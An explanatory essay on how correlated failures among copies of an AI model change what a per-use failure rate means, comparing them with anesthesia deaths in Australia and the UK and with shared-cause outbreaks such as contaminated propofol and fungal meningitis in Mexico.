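# Scattered anesthetic deaths and shared AI failures: how correlation changes an acceptable failure rate

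## What a per-use failure rate says, and what correlation adds

A per-use failure rate is the share of uses of a drug, device or program that end in a defined serious failure, such as deaths per anesthetic given or dangerous errors per task an AI model handles. Medicine relies heavily on such rates because doctors often know how well a treatment works long before anyone knows why. *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, lists general anesthesia first among treatments whose mechanisms are partly unknown. According to the paper, anesthesia changed surgery from 1846 onward, and researchers still debate how it takes away consciousness. Patients accept it anyway because it kills very few of them.

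Some writers ask whether people could accept AI on similar terms. Developers train a modern AI model on data instead of writing out its rules, and the result is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that nobody can fully interpret. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) states the case for accepting it. If doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain how it works, or why it harms some patients and spares others, it seems they may also rely on an AI that is generally reliable for reasons nobody understands. The paper limits this argument to medical outcomes in a narrow sense, and adds that patients who want to decide by their own values still have reason to prefer a system whose reasons they can follow.

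Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares machine learning with drug discovery and finds machine learning more worrying. Doctors prescribe modafinil, a wakefulness drug, although nobody knows how it works, and aspirin, which dates from 1897, was not explained until 1995. Zittrain calls this practice of taking the answer first and the explanation later "intellectual debt". He thinks the debt is often worth taking on, since refusing a life-saving drug for lack of a theory would be pedantic. But without a theory, nobody can predict what a system will do in unusual situations, and the risk grows as such systems become more numerous. Each new drug of unknown mechanism may interact with all the others, so the number of tests needed to find the bad combinations grows far faster than the number of drugs. In practice, the interactions are discovered after the drugs are on the market. Machine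 learning brings this way of working to many fields at once, and its systems also use one another's output.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) argue in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that the methods of drug testing carry over to AI, but that nobody can deduce from its good record that AI will prove reliable too. Clinical research finds the dose, patients and circumstances in which a molecule helps, and the limits beyond which it stops helping. AI developers could map the limits of a model in a similar way. On this account, a failure rate belongs to a system together with its conditions of use, and may no longer hold if those conditions change.

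The comparison also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. A rate of 1 in 100,000 fits both a year of scattered single failures and a long period without failures that ends in a disaster, with thousands of uses failing together.

### Ten million uses a year

A *use* is one anesthetic, or one task that an AI model handles. A *copy* is one running instance of a model. An operator with suitable hardware can run more copies without training the model again, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that their outputs need not be independent. All copies have the same weights, so a defect in one is a *shared flaw*, present in all of them. A *trigger* is the input or circumstance that turns a flaw into a failure. If no trigger occurs, a model can carry a flaw through millions of uses without that flaw causing a failure. Engineers have long made a similar distinction.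 *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and calls a fault dormant until it causes an error.

Suppose a model handles 10 million uses a year (N), and each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance (p) of ending in a serious failure. The expected number of failures is Np, or 100 a year. This is the sum of the chances of failure for every use, so it is the same whether the uses are independent or closely linked. Links between uses change the spread of possible totals around that average. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) similarly warns that when systems flag people by counting matches across many attributes, positive dependence makes extreme outcomes more likely, so calculations that assume independence underestimate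 the false alerts.

The spread takes one more step. Score each use 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of a single score, a standard measure of spread, is p(1 − p). The variance of the yearly total contains N terms of that size, plus a term for every ordered pair of uses. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each contributes rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between any two uses. Together they give

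Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

and the square root of this is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the count itself. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives the bracket in the same way and gets a limit out of it: since no variance can be negative, m equally correlated variables cannot have a correlation below −1/(m − 1). For 10 million uses that is about minus one ten-millionth. The most that negative correlation could achieve is to shrink an already small spread to nothing, so the range that matters runs from r = 0 to r = 1.

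Suppose identical items each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two is r. Once one item has failed, the chance that another given item fails is p + (1 − p)r. Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado use this relationship in *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* to model loans that default together. If p is 1 in 100,000 and r is 0.001, the chance of a second failure is about 1 in 990, roughly a hundred times the ordinary rate. That is still small, and somebody who compared uses two at a time would see the second go well about 989 times out of 990 after the first had failed.

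| Correlation r | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation | What the years look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 | Nearly every year has between 70 and 130 failures |
| 0.001 | 100 | about 1,000 | Many quiet years, and rare years with thousands of failures |
| 1 | 100 | about 32,000 | No failures at all, except that in 1 year in 100,000 all 10 million uses fail |

With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the count in the middle row cannot be distributed symmetrically, because it cannot fall below zero. The formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. One pattern that fits has no failures in 100 years out of 101 and about 10,100 in the remaining year. In a smoother model, where each year's failure rate is drawn from a skewed distribution, about nine years in ten have no failures, and the number of failures in the other years varies widely. Mori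 and colleagues show the same effect on a small scale with 30 loans, each with a one in ten chance of default. If the loans are independent, the most likely number of defaults is three. A correlation of 0.1 moves the most likely number to zero and adds a long tail of outcomes with many defaults.

Correlation therefore makes a failure-free year more likely. We would expect a long clean record from a very safe model, but also, most of the time, from a model with the running example's average failure rate and strongly correlated failures.

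The effect of r also depends heavily on N. A hospital department that gives 1,000 anesthetics a year could have r = 0.001 and hardly notice, since the bracket is about 2 and the standard deviation grows by about 40 percent. At 10 million uses, the same r makes the bracket about 10,000. Even a correlation of one ten-millionth, which no study of individual pairs could detect, doubles the variance at that scale.

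With independent failures, the share of uses that fail in a year gets closer to p as N grows. But with r = 0.001, that share's standard deviation never drops below about 1 in 10,000, ten times p, however large N is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, uses the term "aggregation floor" for this kind of remaining risk. Its theory predicts that the correlated part of the risk persists as the number of agents grows, but its experiments have not yet tested this across population sizes.

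Using a single r for every pair is a simplification. Two copies that serve the same company in the same hour probably have more in common than two that run months apart. The variance formula still holds if r is the average over all pairs, but the average doesn't show where the clusters are. That is why Mori and colleagues sort their loans into sectors, with stronger links within sectors than between them.

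### Why identical copies can fail separately

It is tempting to conclude that copies with the same weights must have r = 1. They need not come anywhere near it.

Copies of a model can share a flaw and still fail independently. Suppose a model summarizes medical notes, and its only flaw is that it misreads a rare abbreviation and gives the wrong dose. Every copy would make this mistake whenever the abbreviation appeared. But if the abbreviation appears in 1 note out of 100,000, and unrelated doctors write the notes in different towns on different days, then about 100 of the 10 million uses in a year go wrong, and knowing that one use failed doesn't help predict whether the next will.

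Anesthesia ordinarily works much like this. Every syringe holds the same drug, and a death usually results from something about the particular patient or operation. If an AI model's true failure rate is fixed and known, and failures in different uses have separate triggers, then 10 million uses of that model produce the same yearly pattern of failures as 10 million uses of many unrelated models with the same rate.

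Systems that are not identical copies can also have correlated failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this experiment and a repetition of it with AI coding agents. Whether systems fail together depends on both their flaws and what triggers them, and identical weights guarantee only that the flaws are the same.

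### Three routes to correlation

Failures among copies of a model become correlated when nobody knows the true failure rate, when one trigger reaches many copies at once, or when the copies influence one another. These sources of correlation can combine, but they produce different patterns of failure over time.

Failures can be correlated because the true rate is unknown. If the developer of the model in the running example thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 91 in a million, the average is 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. The expected number of failures is again 100 a year, but the model will have either about 10 a year or about 910. The uses would be independent to someone who knew the true rate, but for everyone else each failure is a reason to expect more. This makes r roughly 0.00007, which is enough to raise the standard deviation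 from 10 to about 270. The 100 is an average over the developer's beliefs, and averaging the failures over many years would not produce it, because a model with the higher rate has about 910 failures every year until someone repairs or withdraws it.

Ratti and Zuchowski describe how such an underestimate can arise. An image classifier may learn a shortcut, an association with non-medical information that happens to be in the training images, and developers usually find out only when the classifier gets other images wrong. Conditions can also change after testing. If a model learned to recognize COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, every copy would lose accuracy in the same way as the virus mutated and those symptoms became less common among the infected. The individual failures can still happen on different days in different places, but they share the same mistaken estimate.

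Nuclear engineers have argued over a related problem. In risk assessments, they call data for two components "correlated" if both components take their failure rate from the same distribution. Hunt (2000) warns against confusing this with statistical correlation. Hunt also considers the usual treatment too pessimistic because it overestimates how often the group fails. That may well be true for two valves, whose true failure rates can differ even when engineers look both up in the same table. The criticism is harder to apply to copies of one AI model. Given the same mix of inputs, they share one true failure rate, so any error in the estimate applies fully to all of them.

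When one trigger reaches many copies at once, the failures also happen at about the same time. Zittrain gives the example of a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland that went wrong in the summer of 2012 and left millions of customers unable to withdraw cash, send payments or check their balances. The trouble lasted for days. The failure rate per transaction, averaged over many years, might look tolerable. But these failures were a single *shared event*, one occurrence with one cause that made many uses fail together. Its size depended on its *reach*, the largest number of uses that one such event can affect.

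A small change could cause this with the invented flaw in the medical model. Suppose a software vendor adds the rare abbreviation to a standard form and sends the form to 50,000 clinics overnight. The model's weights and its flaw stay the same. But if each clinic uses the model to summarize one note on the new form the next morning, the model will produce 50,000 wrong summaries that morning, as many as the running example would produce in 500 years.

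Someone can also trigger a failure deliberately. Zittrain describes MIT students who painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier classified it as a rifle from every angle. Anyone who finds such an input for one copy of a model can use it on every other copy with the same weights, whenever they choose. The measured failure rate is a poor guide to this risk because testers measured it on the ordinary mix of inputs, and an attacker supplies a different mix.

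The remaining source of correlation is copies using one another's output as input. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews work on groups of similar AI agents and lists several ways they fail as a group: they respond in the same way to common information, pass shared errors along a network, and supervise one another poorly. A copy that writes a wrong figure into a shared file may mislead ten others that read it. Another copy assigned to check the figure may well approve it, since it tends to make the same mistake.

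The systems involved can be very simple. Zittrain retells how a used biology book came to be listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller always set its price at 99.83 percent of a second seller's, and the second always set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Either rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent a round. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites a much larger case, the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules began to act in unison and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The paper's simulations produce correlated failures of the same general kind among AI agents, but they cover only markets, and how far the result extends to other work is an open question.

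This last route makes it hardest to set an acceptable rate by testing. When the rate is unknown, more tests of a single copy narrow the uncertainty, and when copies share a trigger, such tests can at least uncover the flaw. But when copies influence one another, the failure may not exist until many of them run together. According to the financial-markets study, a model could therefore do well on every standard evaluation and still add correlated risk to each system it joins.

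## Deaths in anesthesia: how many, how scattered, and why they are accepted

Anesthesia is a useful benchmark because expert committees have examined individual deaths under it for decades. Their counts give a failure rate per use, though it is less exact than the published figures make it look. The counts also allow a rough check on whether the deaths are separate events.

Every three years the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA), the specialists' professional body, compiles these committees' findings. Its *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024) covers deaths from 2018 to 2020. Six Australian states and territories reported 164 anesthesia-related deaths in 10,495,876 anesthetics, or 1 in 63,999. Anesthesia contributed to these deaths wholly or in part. In 30 of them, the committees were reasonably certain that anesthesia, or something else under the anesthetist's control,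 caused the death by itself. That gives an anesthesia-attributable rate of about 1 in 350,000. One summary passage in the review mistakenly gives 1 in 63,999 as the rate for this narrower group, which overstates it more than fivefold.

Fifteen of the 30 patients died after pulmonary aspiration, in which stomach contents enter the lungs, and nine after anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The other six died of blood clots in the lungs, heart problems, bleeding or respiratory failure. Anesthetists make aspiration less likely by having patients fast and placing a tube in the windpipe, but they cannot eliminate the risk. ANZCA had details of only three of the aspiration cases. In all three, the patient had fasted for long enough and the anesthetist had rated the risk as low.

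The average rate covers patients whose risks differ widely. In 141 of the 164 anesthesia-related deaths, the patient's illness was a significant factor. Only seven of those who died had been healthy or had only mild disease, although most anesthetics are given to such people. Three quarters of the deaths followed emergency surgery, which made up 8 percent of procedures in the previous three-year period. If that share still held, an emergency patient was about 35 times as likely to die from anesthesia-related causes as a patient having planned surgery.

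### How committees classify a death

The Australian committees sort deaths into eight categories. Category 1 covers deaths attributable to anesthesia. Category 2 covers deaths where there is some doubt whether anesthesia was entirely responsible, and Category 3 covers deaths caused by both anesthesia and medical or surgical factors. Categories 4 to 6 cover deaths in which anesthesia played no part, namely deaths from surgical or other factors, inevitable deaths, and deaths nobody could have foreseen. Categories 7 and 8 are for cases the committees cannot assess because information conflicts or is missing. Of the 2,393 deaths they reviewed for 2018–2020, the committees put 30 in Category 1, 20 in Category 2 and 114 in Category 3.

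The committees also record what the anesthetist could or should have done better. They found nothing in 111 of the 164 deaths, or 68 percent, up from 57 percent in 2012–2014. Some of these deaths may still have been avoidable, because the finding means only that the committees saw no better anesthetic technique available. ANZCA adds that in some cases the decision to operate may itself have led to the death.

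New South Wales reported 139 of the 164 deaths behind the published rate, or about 1 in 31,000 of its anesthetics. Queensland reported 11, or about 1 in 280,000. The two states are neighbors served by the same specialist college, so a ninefold difference in actual danger is hard to believe. The total would have been about 330 deaths if every region had matched New South Wales's rate, and about 40 at Queensland's.

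Reporting rules may explain some of this. New South Wales requires practitioners by law to report deaths and checks their reports against lists from public hospitals, while reporting in Queensland is voluntary. But Queensland's committee reviewed more deaths, 1,142 against 912, and found that anesthesia had contributed to 1 percent of them, compared with 15 percent in New South Wales. Queensland put 258 deaths in Category 4 (surgical) and six in Category 3 (shared), while New South Wales put 45 in Category 4 and 105 in Category 3. The two committees probably distinguish surgical from shared deaths differently, though they may also receive different kinds of cases.

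Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, with 28 percent of Australia's population, sent no data because the pandemic had left them short of staff and resources. The Australian rate also excludes New Zealand, which instead reviews all deaths within 30 days of surgery. ANZCA is confident that the remaining regions reflect the trends in the missing ones. This is difficult to check, since Victoria's count had risen from 28 to 58 in its last reported period.

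Death rates also depend on how anesthetics are counted. The Clinical Excellence Commission, which supports New South Wales's own committee for this work, reports two rates for 2021 in *Activities of the Special Committee Investigating Deaths Under Anaesthesia* (2024): 1 in 14,012 for deaths to which anesthesia contributed and 1 in 63,691 for deaths it directly caused. The commission took its denominator from hospital admission records, which showed 700,609 anesthetic episodes that year. ANZCA's figures for the same state come to more than twice as many episodes a year. The state's rate for direct deaths happens to be almost the same as ANZCA's rate for all anesthesia-related deaths, so anyone who compares the headline numbers will compare different things.

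Studies from elsewhere vary still more. Sato, Ida and colleagues (2020), in *Perianesthetic death*, found 41 deaths from any cause within 48 hours among 46,378 patients at a Japanese university hospital, or about 1 in 1,100. Pignaton, Braz and colleagues (2016), in *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, cite an earlier rate of 1.12 anesthesia-related deaths per 10,000 at their Brazilian teaching hospital, about seven times the Australian figure. Some of that gap is probably real, but the definitions and patients also differ. A figure such as "anesthesia kills 1 in 100,000" is therefore usable as a standard for something else only if the patients and the kind of death are specified.

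### Cardiac arrests in the United Kingdom

British anesthetists looked at cardiac arrests, which are more common than deaths and therefore easier to study. For a year, their Seventh National Audit Project (NAP7) collected reports of arrests from almost all National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and some private ones, and a panel reviewed each arrest. The project also surveyed more than 10,000 anesthetists about their experience and sampled over 24,000 anesthetics in detail to describe ordinary practice. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP7 report on perioperative cardiac arrest* (2023), there were 881 arrests in an estimated 2.71 million anesthetics, or about 1 in 3,000.

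Three quarters of these patients survived the initial arrest. When hospitals filed their reports, 60 percent were still alive, including 44 percent who had already gone home. Many arrests had more than one key cause, and the panel judged anesthesia to be one in 40 percent of arrests, surgery in 35 percent and the patient's condition in 82 percent. The rate of 1 in 3,000 is therefore not a rate of deaths or of failures by anesthetists.

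In *Perioperative cardiac arrest deaths in low-risk patients*, Cook, Davies and colleagues looked for the deaths patients fear most, the unexpected deaths of fairly healthy people. They started with the 235 cardiac arrests in patients whom hospitals had graded as healthy or mildly ill. They excluded 200 survivors and 24 patients who had died from what the panel considered an unstoppable process. Of the remaining 11, seven had clearly been sicker than their grade implied and one was high-risk for other reasons, which left three deaths. One of those three patients had a broken hip and probably reacted to bone cement, and many anesthetists would not have called that patient low-risk.

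Three deaths in a year is very low, but the count depends on the exclusions. An "unstoppable process" could include uncontrollable bleeding or drug-resistant anaphylaxis that began during the operation, and the family of a healthy patient who died that way would surely call the death unexpected. The project put the arrest rate in this group at about 1 in 8,000, which implies a death rate of roughly 1 in 54,000 if all 35 patients who died are counted, although that includes deaths from surgery and misgraded patients. Reporting was also incomplete. Two of the three deaths occurred in private hospitals, and Soar, Kane and Armstrong estimate in *NAP7 headlines and summary of key findings* that the project received only about 10 percent of the data it wanted from that sector.

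The familiar figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from a card that the Royal College of Anaesthetists published for patients in 2019, before NAP7 reported. It refers to death as a direct result of anesthesia in a healthy adult having routine surgery. The same card puts anaphylaxis at 1 in 10,000 and waking during the anesthetic at 1 in 20,000. The Australian data suggest that 1 in 100,000 is a high estimate. Healthy or mildly ill patients received more than half of 10.5 million anesthetics, and there were seven anesthesia-related deaths among them, a rate below 1 in 750,000. All seven deaths were in New South Wales, however, so the true national rate may be higher.

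### Are the deaths independent?

If 164 independent deaths are expected, the actual count has a standard deviation of about 13, or 8 percent, by the variance formula given earlier. The Australian totals vary by about that much.

| Period | Anesthesia-related deaths | Per million people per year | New South Wales | Victoria | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | 112 | 2.73 | 53 | 40 | 19 |
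| 2006–08 | 124 | 2.79 | 92 | 21 | 7 |
| 2009–11 | 156 | 3.01 | 125 | 18 | 11 |
| 2012–14 | 200 | 2.96 | 156 | 28 | 2 |
| 2015–17 | 239 | 3.29 | 151 | 58 | 8 |
| 2018–20 | 164 | 2.96 | 139 | no data | 7 |

ANZCA describes the range from 2.73 to 3.29 as a decade of consistency, but the lower figure dates from 2003–05, so the range covers 18 years. A chi-squared test can show whether the death totals vary more than chance would predict. For each period, the difference between the actual number of deaths and the number expected at the overall rate per head is squared, then divided by the expected number. If deaths were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the results for the six periods would add up to about 5. They add up to about 3.4, so the totals are, if anything, slightly steadier than chance alone would make them.

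The steadiness of these six totals puts a rough limit on r, the correlation between two uses. By ordinary statistical standards, the totals are consistent with a variance up to about three times what it would be if deaths were independent. With around 10 million anesthetics in a period, that allows an average r of at most about one in five million, far below the 0.001 in the earlier AI example.

Small clusters, however, could go undetected. If all 164 deaths had come in pairs, each with a single cause, such as two patients given the same mislabeled drug, the standard deviation would rise from 13 to 18, an increase that six totals cannot reliably detect. Four clusters of five deaths each, with all the other deaths separate, would raise it only to about 16. A contaminated batch that killed five patients in one hospital would be a serious scandal but would hardly show in the national count.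 A shared event that killed 100 people would show, but 18 years without one does not rule out such events happening once a century.

The state figures also make the steady national rate less impressive. Between 2003–05 and 2012–14, the count in New South Wales nearly tripled while Western Australia's fell from 19 to 2. Independent deaths at a constant rate would almost never produce changes this large. The most likely explanation is that the counting changed. New South Wales, for example, began to include deaths under sedation in September 2012. A new reporting rule affects thousands of records at once without harming any patient, so the shared cause may be in the records rather than the operating rooms. Some of the changes happened to cancel out, as in 2006–08, when the count rose by 39 in New South Wales and fell by 31 in Victoria and Western Australia combined.

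The annual figures in the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Activities of the Special Committee Investigating Deaths Under Anaesthesia* (2020) allow a finer test. New South Wales averaged 48 anesthesia-related deaths a year from 2010 to 2020, with 28 in 2018, 53 in 2019 and 56 in 2020. Chance alone would produce a year as low as 2018 only about once in a thousand years, so something else probably lowered the count, even though hospitals had notified the committee of more deaths than usual that year. But shared events would show up as unusually bad years, and the worst of the 11 had 57 deaths, well within the range expected by chance with an average of 48.

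The same data also show a milder dependence between deaths. Where the time of death was known, 8 percent of anesthesia-related deaths fell between 7 and 8 in the evening, about twice what an even spread over the day would give, and just over half of these patients had had urgent orthopedic surgery. Patients who share a shift, a ward or a hospital also share some of its risks. *Perioperative cardiac arrest* (2025), an editorial in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, urges health systems to reduce variation in care between institutions. Such differences raise the risk of death for some groups of patients, but they don't cause many deaths from a single event.

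The causes of death are stronger evidence for independence than the totals. Aspiration depends on what is in one patient's stomach, and anaphylaxis on how one patient's immune system reacts, so each event usually harms only one person. A faulty machine is one of the more obvious ways to harm several patients, but ANZCA lists no death in 2018–2020 to which equipment failure contributed. However, the committees' classification has no category for a cause that links deaths. If a bad drug killed one patient in each of four states, each committee might well record a single adverse reaction, and ANZCA, which sees no primary case records, would have little chance of connecting the deaths.

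### Why people accept the remaining deaths

The patient who bears the risk of an anesthetic also stands to benefit, and usually agrees to it beforehand. Cook and colleagues cite the UK Supreme Court's 2015 Montgomery ruling, which requires doctors to disclose any risk a reasonable patient would consider significant, and see a strong argument for telling every patient about the risk of death, however small. Practice falls short of this. In 71 percent of adult cardiac arrests, the NAP7 team found no evidence that anyone had formally scored the patient's risk before surgery, and emergency patients, who account for most of the Australian deaths, have little time to consider the risk.

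This kind of consent doesn't depend on deaths being independent, because a patient with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying has the same chance whether such deaths come singly or in groups. Correlation matters only indirectly. It makes a good record less informative about the risk, and patients can only agree to a risk that somebody has estimated properly. A patient's consent also doesn't cover other people whom the same event might harm.

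The alternative is usually worse. Anesthesia treats nothing by itself, as the Clinical Excellence Commission points out; patients receive it so that a surgeon can operate. It therefore makes sense to compare an operation under anesthesia with surgery on a conscious patient, or with leaving a hip fracture or bowel obstruction untreated. For a fit adult, the benefit is large and the anesthetic adds very little risk. The case is weaker for the frail patients who make up most of the deaths. ANZCA thinks that a better understanding of risk could lead some of them to treatment without surgery, and the chair of the New South Wales committee has warned repeatedly about operations that do the patient no good. This comparison also applies to each patient separately and depends only on the average risk, so it too remains valid if failures are correlated.

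Rescue depends on emergencies happening independently. In the NAP7 sample, 1 anesthetic in 18 involved a potentially serious complication, yet only about 1 in 3,000 led to cardiac arrest. Many of those complications would not have been fatal anyway, but anesthesia teams also managed the vast majority effectively. A senior anesthetist was present at the start of the anesthetic in 97 percent of the arrest cases. Soar and colleagues report that resuscitation began within a minute in 78 percent, and that when staff called for more anesthetists, they usually arrived within a minute. Initial survival was 75 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for other cardiac arrests in hospital. The patients differ, so the whole gap cannot be credited to faster rescue, and the panel found elements of poor care before the arrest in 32 percent of cases. Even so, the low death rate is partly due to people stepping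 in, which they can do because the patients in neighboring rooms are usually fine. If many patients collapsed together, there would not be enough anesthetists.

Review also depends on deaths coming slowly. The six Australian regions had about one anesthesia-related death a week. In New South Wales, a small group screens every report and asks the anesthetist for details if the anesthetic may have played a part. The full committee then discusses the case without names, and the chair writes to the anesthetist with its conclusions. The committee met four times in 2020, so about a dozen more anesthesia-related deaths would occur in the state between meetings. Most of those deaths would have causes other than those already under review, and a lesson from one death can still protect nearly everyone exposed to the same danger. If a single cause killed the same number of people in one day, the review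 would come too late to save any of them.

Reviewing deaths has probably saved lives. The committee began work in 1960 and, according to the Clinical Excellence Commission, has examined more than 10,000 deaths since then. After its first interim report, in 1963, many general practitioners stopped giving anesthetics, and anesthetic mortality in the state fell by about 40 percent between 1960 and 1967. That account comes from the committee's own history, and hospitals were hiring more specialists in the same years, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the reviews.

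The wider lessons reach anesthetists much later than the individual letters do. The cover letter to the Clinical Excellence Commission's *SCIDUA Annual Report 2020* (2023) is dated April 2023, and ANZCA's *Safety of Anaesthesia 2018 to 2020 report released* (2024) appeared on December 11, 2024, almost four years after the period it covers. If the earlier pace had continued during that gap, anesthetists in the six regions would have given about 14 million more anesthetics, with some 220 anesthesia-related deaths. Doctors and patients can tolerate such a delay when the deaths have separate causes and nobody expects the next year to be much worse than the last.

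## Anesthetic harms that did share a cause

Some anesthetic deaths have had a common cause. Patients in one hospital receive drugs from the same manufacturer, sometimes from the same vial, and one anesthetist may treat hundreds of them in a year. It is therefore fair to object that anesthetic failures were never fully independent and that people accept anesthesia anyway. If so, correlation between copies of an AI model would be nothing new and a weak reason for a stricter standard. The objection's strength depends on how large these shared events became and what limited them.

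### Contaminated propofol

Propofol is the world's most frequently used intravenous anesthetic. It does not dissolve in water, so manufacturers mix it into an emulsion of soybean oil, egg phosphatide (a fat from egg yolk) and glycerol. Bacteria and fungi thrive on these ingredients at room temperature. The US Food and Drug Administration approved propofol in October 1989. In May and June 1990, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received reports of four clusters of infections and fevers after surgery, each in a different state. CDC's *Postsurgical Infections Associated with an Extrinsically Contaminated Intravenous Anesthetic Agent* describes a test in which 10 to 100 bacteria per milliliter of propofol multiplied about ten-thousandfold within 24 hours.

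The largest cluster was in Michigan, where 13 of 56 surgical patients at one hospital developed infections within two weeks. Staff there had left propofol in an infusion pump at the end of one operation and used it in the next. At each of the four hospitals, investigators linked the cases to infusions prepared by a single anesthetist there, and unopened ampules were sterile. The hospitals had used different production lots, and the investigators found three different microbes, so the clusters had separate triggers. But they all involved propofol, an emulsion that turned a small lapse in hygiene into a serious infection. Such lapses were common. In two surveys, between 48 and 90 percent of anesthesia staff reused syringes on several patients.

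*Infectious Disease Risk Associated with Contaminated Propofol Anesthesia, 1989–2014* (Zorrilla-Vaca, Escandón-Vargas and colleagues, 2016) found 20 published outbreaks, with 144 patients (about seven per outbreak) and 10 deaths. The outbreaks lasted from 8 hours to 65 days. The true numbers are probably much higher. The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, had 345 US cases of infection or fever after propofol on file for 1989 to 2004 and never published them. The reviewers also found no reports from low-income countries, where they think staff reuse syringes and vials more often.

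Microbes can enter propofol during manufacture or after someone opens the vial. None of the 20 outbreaks came from a contaminated batch, but Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed reports. They separately mention 41 infections in 2009 that a US government report traced to a single batch, and nine possible cases that Australian authorities linked to propofol in 2014. The 2009 batch infected nearly six times as many people as the average published outbreak. A batch can supply many hospitals, and careful handling at the bedside does not protect patients from a drug that arrives contaminated.

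Manufacturers later added substances that slow microbial growth, but outbreaks continued. In 2007, several clusters of patients developed fever and chills after receiving propofol for gastrointestinal procedures. *The Propofol Safety Review* (Meyer, 2007) reports that investigators found staff had used single-use vials for more than one patient, and that FDA tests of many vials and lots found no contamination. The FDA told clinicians to use each vial or syringe for only one patient and, in operating rooms, to finish it within six hours of opening. The emulsion still feeds microbes, but under this rule a vial contaminated after opening can harm only one patient.

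### Meningitis in Durango and Matamoros

On September 13, 2022, a woman came to a hospital in Durango, Mexico, with a persistent headache and disorientation, two months after a cesarean section under epidural anesthesia. Antibiotics, antivirals and tuberculosis drugs did not help, and she died in November. García-Rodríguez, Duque-Molina and colleagues (2024), in *Outbreak of Fusarium solani Meningitis in Immunocompetent Persons Associated With Neuraxial Blockade*, report that 1,801 people had spinal or epidural anesthesia at four private hospitals between May 2022 and February 2023. Eighty of them developed meningitis and 41 died. Most were young women who had had cesareans. By comparison, the six Australian regions described earlier recorded 30 deaths attributable to anesthesia in three years.

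National authorities learned of the cases only on November 3, about six months after the first suspect procedures, and a laboratory identified the fungus eight days later. *Fusarium solani* rarely infects the brain, and hardly ever in people with healthy immune systems, so doctors had little reason to look for it. Half the patients had symptoms within a week of surgery, but the median time from surgery to hospital admission was 78 days. Thirty-three of the 41 patients who died had been admitted to hospital before November 6. The wait for antifungal drugs fell from 55 days for the first patient to one day for the last. Patients who waited more than five days were about twice as likely to die, although the analysis did not adjust for how ill they were.

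Investigators first suspected the drugs. The Pan American Health Organization's *Meningitis of unknown origin* (2022) reports that regulators quarantined batches of anesthetic and morphine from one manufacturer but found no *Fusarium solani* in the batches they tested. Prosecutors later blamed an anesthesiologist who, they alleged, had carried contaminated morphine from one hospital to another. The Gleaner's *Mexico blames anaesthesiologist for 35 meningitis deaths* (2023) explains that some small Mexican hospitals lack a pharmacy or permission to handle opioids, so anesthesiologists bring their own. In *Fusariosis in Mexico*, Rodriguez-Vargas, López-Soliz and colleagues (2026) instead suspect the local anesthetic bupivacaine. The evidence favors local contamination of one drug or the other, because a contaminated factory batch would probably have caused cases at other hospitals too.

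A similar outbreak followed in Matamoros, on the Texas border. On May 8, 2023, the CDC heard of two Texas patients with suspected fungal meningitis after epidural anesthesia there, and five days later the authorities closed two clinics. *Update on Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis Among US Residents* (Smith, Gold and colleagues, 2024) dates the period of risk from January 1, about four months before the CDC was alerted. The final US investigation, *Fungal Meningitis in US Patients Who Received Epidural Anesthesia in Matamoros, Mexico* (2026), counted 24 US cases and 12 deaths. The same anesthesiologist had given all 24 epidurals, and the fungus from the two clinics was closely related genetically. Live Science's *Deadly fungal meningitis outbreak linked to cosmetic procedures in Mexico* (2023) gives a World Health Organization figure of 547 people who had procedures at the clinics that year.

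Many of the patients had traveled for cosmetic surgery and fell ill after returning home. Smith, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis in US Patients who Received Surgical Procedures*, found that the patients entered the hospital an average of 52 days after the procedure. US officials tried to contact 233 people who might have been exposed and reached only 170. Rodriguez-Vargas and colleagues note that Mexico has no national surveillance system for invasive fungal infections, which makes it impossible to catch such outbreaks early.

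The usual measures of anesthetic safety can also miss deaths like these. Most of the Durango patients would still have been alive at the 48-hour cutoff in the Japanese study and the 30-day cutoff in New Zealand. A low published death rate is therefore weaker evidence against slow shared harms than against sudden ones.

### Flaws in the drug itself

A flaw in every dose of a drug can still harm patients one at a time. Halothane, an anesthetic gas, came into use worldwide in 1956 as a non-flammable alternative to ether. *Halothane*, a review of the drug's place in anesthesia, dates the first recognized case of liver injury to 1958, in a 39-year-old woman. Some patients had a mild hepatitis that cleared up without treatment. Others had acute liver failure, which killed most of them, according to *Halothane-induced hepatitis*.

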